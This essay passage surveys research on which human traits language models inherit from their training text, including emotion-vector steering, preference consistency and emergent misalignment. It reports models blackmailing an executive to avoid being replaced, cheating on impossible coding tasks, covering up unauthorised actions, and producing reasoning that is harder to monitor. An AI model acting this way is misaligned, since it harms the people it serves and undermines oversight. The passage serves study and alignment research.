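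The formula is still a poor substitute for kindness. An agent with a large α could increase its utility by making better-off people poorer. A more realistic imitation of human feelings might bring other problems, since someone who loves a neighbour may also hate whoever hurts that neighbour. Training could also go wrong. A machine rewarded for making people happy could come to care about smiles rather than happiness.

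Human kindness may not be a safe model for a very powerful machine. People who are kind to their friends and pets often pay little attention to the suffering of farm animals, which can't return favors or defend themselves. Researchers could study this by training agents with the same social instincts but very different amounts of computing power, then checking whether the more powerful agents keep treating the weaker ones well.

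## Which human traits do language models take from human writing?

Today's most capable AI systems are language models, which are trained on human writing. This makes them weak evidence about which traits every intelligent mind must have, but they let us see how much of human character a machine can pick up from text, without a body, a childhood or a history of natural selection.

### Ghosts and animals

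Karpathy describes three pressures that shape language models and expects a different trait from each. Most of what a model learns comes from imitating human text, so it becomes a "shape shifter" that can write like almost anyone in its training data. Reinforcement learning on set problems gives it a tendency to guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a model on many users and keep the ones that people come back to, and Karpathy thinks this makes a model seek approval and flatter people. Animals evolved under other pressures, which gave them fear, disgust and a drive for status. They also needed more even abilities, because failing at almost any task could kill them, whereas a model can be very bad at some tasks and stay in use.

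Chatbots do flatter people, but "urge" and "crave" are strong words, because Karpathy infers chatbots' inner wants from the pressures that shaped them. That inference can be unreliable, as the CoinRun agents showed when they ran past the coin they had been trained to reach.

Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of its birth, far too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have built the skill in. Developers don't know how to repeat that process, so they train models to imitate internet documents. Karpathy calls this stage, known as pretraining, "crappy evolution". Patel objected that evolution mainly gave us a way to learn, rather than knowledge, since our DNA is far too small to list every connection in a brain. Karpathy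 answered that pretraining provides both knowledge and ways of solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving, which he calls the "cognitive core". If such a core still reasoned well but no longer reacted to insults and deadlines as a person would, we would know that it could reason without those reactions.

Text can also pass on motives that nothing in a model's own history would produce. Drexler argued that developers don't select AI systems for staying alive, but the people who wrote the training text wanted to stay alive, and many also wanted money and power. A model learns to predict how such people think, and it can behave the same way when the context prompts it to. *The Resource Frame* calls this the "mimicry channel". Drexler thinks patterns learned this way depend on context, unlike an animal's survival drive.

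This suggests a way to tell a drive from a learned role. A drive is a standing tendency, so it should persist through a change of name, story or conversation partner, while a role should change with them. A hungry actor is still hungry when he stops playing Hamlet, but he no longer wants to avenge Hamlet's father. The distinction is less clear if a model plays the same character nearly all the time, as a commercial assistant does.

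### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's assistants. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories and calculated

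emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all the emotions

The researchers then removed patterns that were also common in unemotional text. The resulting list of numbers, called a vector, describes how the model's activity shifts when that emotion is relevant. To check that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words, they wrote a message from someone who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for a bad back. They changed only the dose, and the readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

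The vectors also affect which activities the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and scored the activities the way chess federations score players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model processed some of the activities, the scores of those activities rose by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that increase means the model would choose an activity about 77% of the time over one that previously had the same score. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the scores by 303 points.

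The effect on behaviour was larger still. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned that its company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him 22% of the time. A small boost to the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and a boost of the same size to "calm" lowered it to zero. Suppressing "calm" raised it to 66%. (The test used an early version of the model, because the finished one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.) Boosting either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so bad moods alone don't explain the results. A strong boost to "angry" also reduced blackmail, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

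The same vectors affected how often the model cheated. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they boosted it. In one of the boosted runs, the model's writing stayed calm and methodical while it cheated.

These vectors look more like part of a learned role than like drives. The same vector responds to desperation in the user, in a fictional character and in the assistant. It mostly tracks whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model can still look back at earlier text, so it may keep track of a character's mood without representing it constantly. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and take no position on whether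 the model feels anything. Blackmail would do the executive in the test about the same harm whether the model was desperate or only playing a desperate character.

Assistants don't take on all human states from text equally. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent hunger and tiredness, but observe that assistants seldom express them outside role play, with odd exceptions such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 claiming to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Desperation may carry over more easily than hunger because an assistant doesn't need to eat but does meet situations that fit desperation. The "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed during a long programming job that it had used 501,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a limited budget and still had work to do. A human programmer with an hour left before a deadline is in a similar position.

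### Do models have consistent preferences?

If a model only repeated scraps of other people's opinions, its preferences should often contradict one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two events and made it answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the events, and then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers:

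P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μx and μy are the average utilities of events x and y, and the variances σx² and σy² measure how much those utilities vary from one answer to the next. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve. If μx is 3, μy is 2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the answers of larger models better. Larger models also contradicted themselves less, for example by preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that answered at random would form such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, while the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the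 time.

Some of these preferences are very human. Offered $1,000 now or a larger sum later, GPT-4o valued future money roughly in proportion to

1 / (1 + kn)

where n is the delay in months and k measures impatience. If k is 0.1, money loses half its value over the first ten months but only another sixth over the next ten. People also tend to discount the future like this, which leads them to plan sensibly for next year and then give in when a temptation is close. An engineer would hardly choose this trait for an assistant, so human writing is a likely source.

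Some traits are stranger. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. So a model can pick up more than the opinions people openly state, or combine what it has read into a ranking that hardly anyone would defend.

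Mazeika and colleagues' experiment shows that large language models play a consistent role, but not that the models have a drive to bring about the events they rank highly. Mazeika and colleagues say that value systems have emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense". But a novelist could fill in the same questionnaire for one of her characters with perfect consistency, and the answers had no consequences for anyone. To show a drive, a model would have to give up something for those events, such as success at its task, in several different roles. The experiment's open-ended questions only begin to test this.

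Larger models agreed with one another more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. They were also more opposed to future changes in their strongly held preferences, though the researchers stress that this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes.

### Agents with nothing to do

How people spend their free time shows something of what they want. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave AI agents something close to free time. He told each agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want". An agent could save notes and send messages to a human operator, but it could not run programs or act on the outside world. Szeider ran six models three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent saw its last message from one cycle at the start of the next.

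| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent experimenting on itself | Runs spent theorising about its own nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent studied ant colonies and invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave "negative pheromones" to warn others away from bad routes. It couldn't run the program it wrote, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it read its own notes first, and it described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. An Opus agent compared its identity to a jazz improvisation, and after the operator mentioned being mortal, it reflected that it could not recover wasted cycles.

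The agents' exploration looks like curiosity, but the instructions said that the agent was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so a model that was only playing this role would explore too. The differences between the models are more informative, because all six had the same instructions. GPT-5 and o3 invented work for themselves in every run, which Szeider attributes to training that favours completing tasks. This might be a weak drive to be productive, or just the usual way these models play an agent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Szeider never varied the starting instructions.

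No agent asked for greater abilities, complained about its tools or tried to carry on after its session ended. Human writing is full of people who do such things, so imitation of people in general can't fully explain how these agents behaved. However, nobody threatened to shut them down early, and ten cycles is a short time.

Another experiment in the same study shows how easily a model can take over another model's role. Szeider gave each finished history to all six models and asked the agent to rate its own inner experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). A model that continued another model's history was therefore rating a character that the other model had created. Grok 4 averaged 1 when it continued its own histories and 9.3 when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. Its description of itself depended heavily on whose history it had inherited, as we would expect of a role, and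 this is a good reason to distrust such self-reports.

### How deep does the character go?

Developers build the assistant's character on what the model has already learned from human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with those in the version that had only been through pretraining. The correlation was 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, so most of the pattern was there before anyone trained the model to be an assistant. Later training made the model more reflective and gloomy, and less playful, enthusiastic and spiteful. In one case, it also made the character sound more like a person. When asked how it felt about Anthropic one day withdrawing it, the earlier version wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the finished assistant wrote that it found "something unsettling about obsolescence".

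A little training on a narrow subject can change a language model's character on many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure computer code without warning them. The models then gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally bad in both cases, but only the examples without such a reason suggested an assistant willing to harm people. The models probably learned what sort of character they were playing and then behaved as that character would in other conversations.

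Good behaviour can spread as well, though it seems to take more effort. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to the models' safety training, which was almost all ordinary chat and hardly covered situations where the model could act by itself. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. When they gave the AI in one of the tests a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more, which suggests that much of the misbehaviour belonged to a role. Misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name was not the only influence.

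Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| What the training examples showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | none | 22% |
| An assistant resisting a similar temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An assistant resisting and explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
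| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An assistant advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The examples of an assistant giving advice improved behavior the most for their length, even though the assistant in them faced no temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. An AI had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and without this step the model misbehaved 19% of the time. Stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the constitution, also reduced one measured rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

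Examples of good conduct may teach a model little because many different characters would behave the same way. A kind assistant would refuse to blackmail an executive, but so would a timid one, or one that suspected a test. The reasons for an action do more to narrow down what kind of character is acting. A result from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fits this explanation. They trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave, then on examples of conduct. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had learned from first.

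*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is much less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

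The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training can improve a model's behaviour on a test without fixing it elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Some training methods generalised better, but they were exceptions, and the experiments used older models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey was writing about models that people use for long and varied work, which gives them many more chances to act out of character. It seems that small changes can affect the assistant's whole character, but training in one kind of situation may not change how it behaves in others.

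### Alien drives or human concepts?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with a jumble of shallow drives that people would find alien. If they are right, the friendly assistant is a thin layer over something very different, and the difference could have catastrophic effects when the AI gains more power or faces unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, answered them in an essay about their book.

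Carlsmith thinks language models are likely to have more human motives than the comparison with evolution suggests. Natural selection could not make early humans value genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can build on them. Carlsmith accepts that a model may know what honesty is without caring about it, but he thinks that learning the concept so early makes it more likely to become part of what the model wants.

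Carlsmith also observes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown so far, they have usually done so for reasons we can recognise, such as completing a task, being helpful, acting out a persona or perhaps surviving. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. He complains that pessimists count each alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many times models behave well in new situations as evidence that it is easy. Researchers have also found many human concepts inside models, but critics who look for concepts without human names point out that researchers mostly find what they can already describe.

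The emotion experiments partly support Carlsmith. Boosting a human concept changed the model's choices and actions, so the model was using the concept for more than understanding stories. But the change led the model to blackmail someone. Human writing includes many people who behave badly when cornered, so motives learned from it can be familiar and still dangerous.

Carlsmith also argues that safe motives don't have to be human ones. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would, yet many are reliable enough to use. An AI left to run the future by itself would need almost exactly the right values, because it might pursue any error in them to an extreme. An AI that only has to follow instructions safely can have motives much less like ours, provided that it reliably rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its reasons for rejecting them could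 differ from ours.

Suppose a bank clerk has never stolen because he has a horror of the colour green, and all the banknotes are green. He is as safe to employ as an honest clerk until the bank issues a blue note. Carlsmith concedes that AIs with strange motives pose this sort of problem. It is harder to predict what they will do in a new situation, and an AI that wants something badly enough may find a harmful way to get it that its aversions don't cover. He thinks it quite plausible that we would find the motives of current models very strange if we really understood them. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to restrain machines more intelligent than people, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

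They disagree more about how alien AI could be without humanity dying out than about how alien it is. Carlsmith has the stronger argument about the concepts that models take from human writing. The evidence about motives is still thin, because most tests examine a model while it is playing the role of the assistant.

### Does reinforcement learning make models less human?

Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which lets models learn from their own successes and rely less on copying people. AlphaZero, which did not learn from human games, found plans that grandmasters would not have considered. We might therefore expect language models to become less human as imitation accounts for less of their training.

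Experiments from 2026 have produced conflicting results about how well the effects of text last through further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their documents and stories lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after further training taught the model to reason. Documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference on more realistic tests. If a company's additional documents can lose their influence, some traits from ordinary human writing might fade too. But a model learns from far more ordinary writing, which also teaches it the language and much of the knowledge it needs for its tasks, so the influence of that writing should be harder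 to displace.

Emotion concepts, at least, were still active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during reinforcement learning. Sofroniew and colleagues examined records of its training tasks and found that the "panicked" vector became active when a search for a username returned nothing, and the "frustrated" vector when a program did not respond as expected. In one record, the model repeatedly called its answer absolutely final and then decided to check again, as an anxious person might. In these cases, reinforcement learning seems to have made use of emotion concepts the model learned from people.

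Models' reasoning may be changing faster. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people follow it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Carlsmith got a "creepy" impression of a "strange, alien mind" from some written reasoning published by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. None of this proves that reinforcement learning is the cause or that the models have different goals, and people also do much of their thinking without words.

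A model could become less human in its methods but keep much the same motives. Drexler points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Reward could teach a model to prove theorems in ways no mathematician would think of, yet leave its manners and its reaction to a deadline unchanged. But it could also strengthen whatever motives help with tasks, such as a reluctance to stop before the work is done.

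Developers could investigate this by saving copies of one model at several stages of reinforcement learning. Researchers could then measure each copy's emotion vectors, ask it to choose between the same pairs of events, and observe what it does without a task. They would also have to give each copy several names and roles, since otherwise they might only learn how the assistant's character had changed. If human traits faded at about the same rate in every role, reinforcement learning would be making the model less human. If only the traits that help with tasks remained, we would have a better idea of which traits are useful to a working mind.
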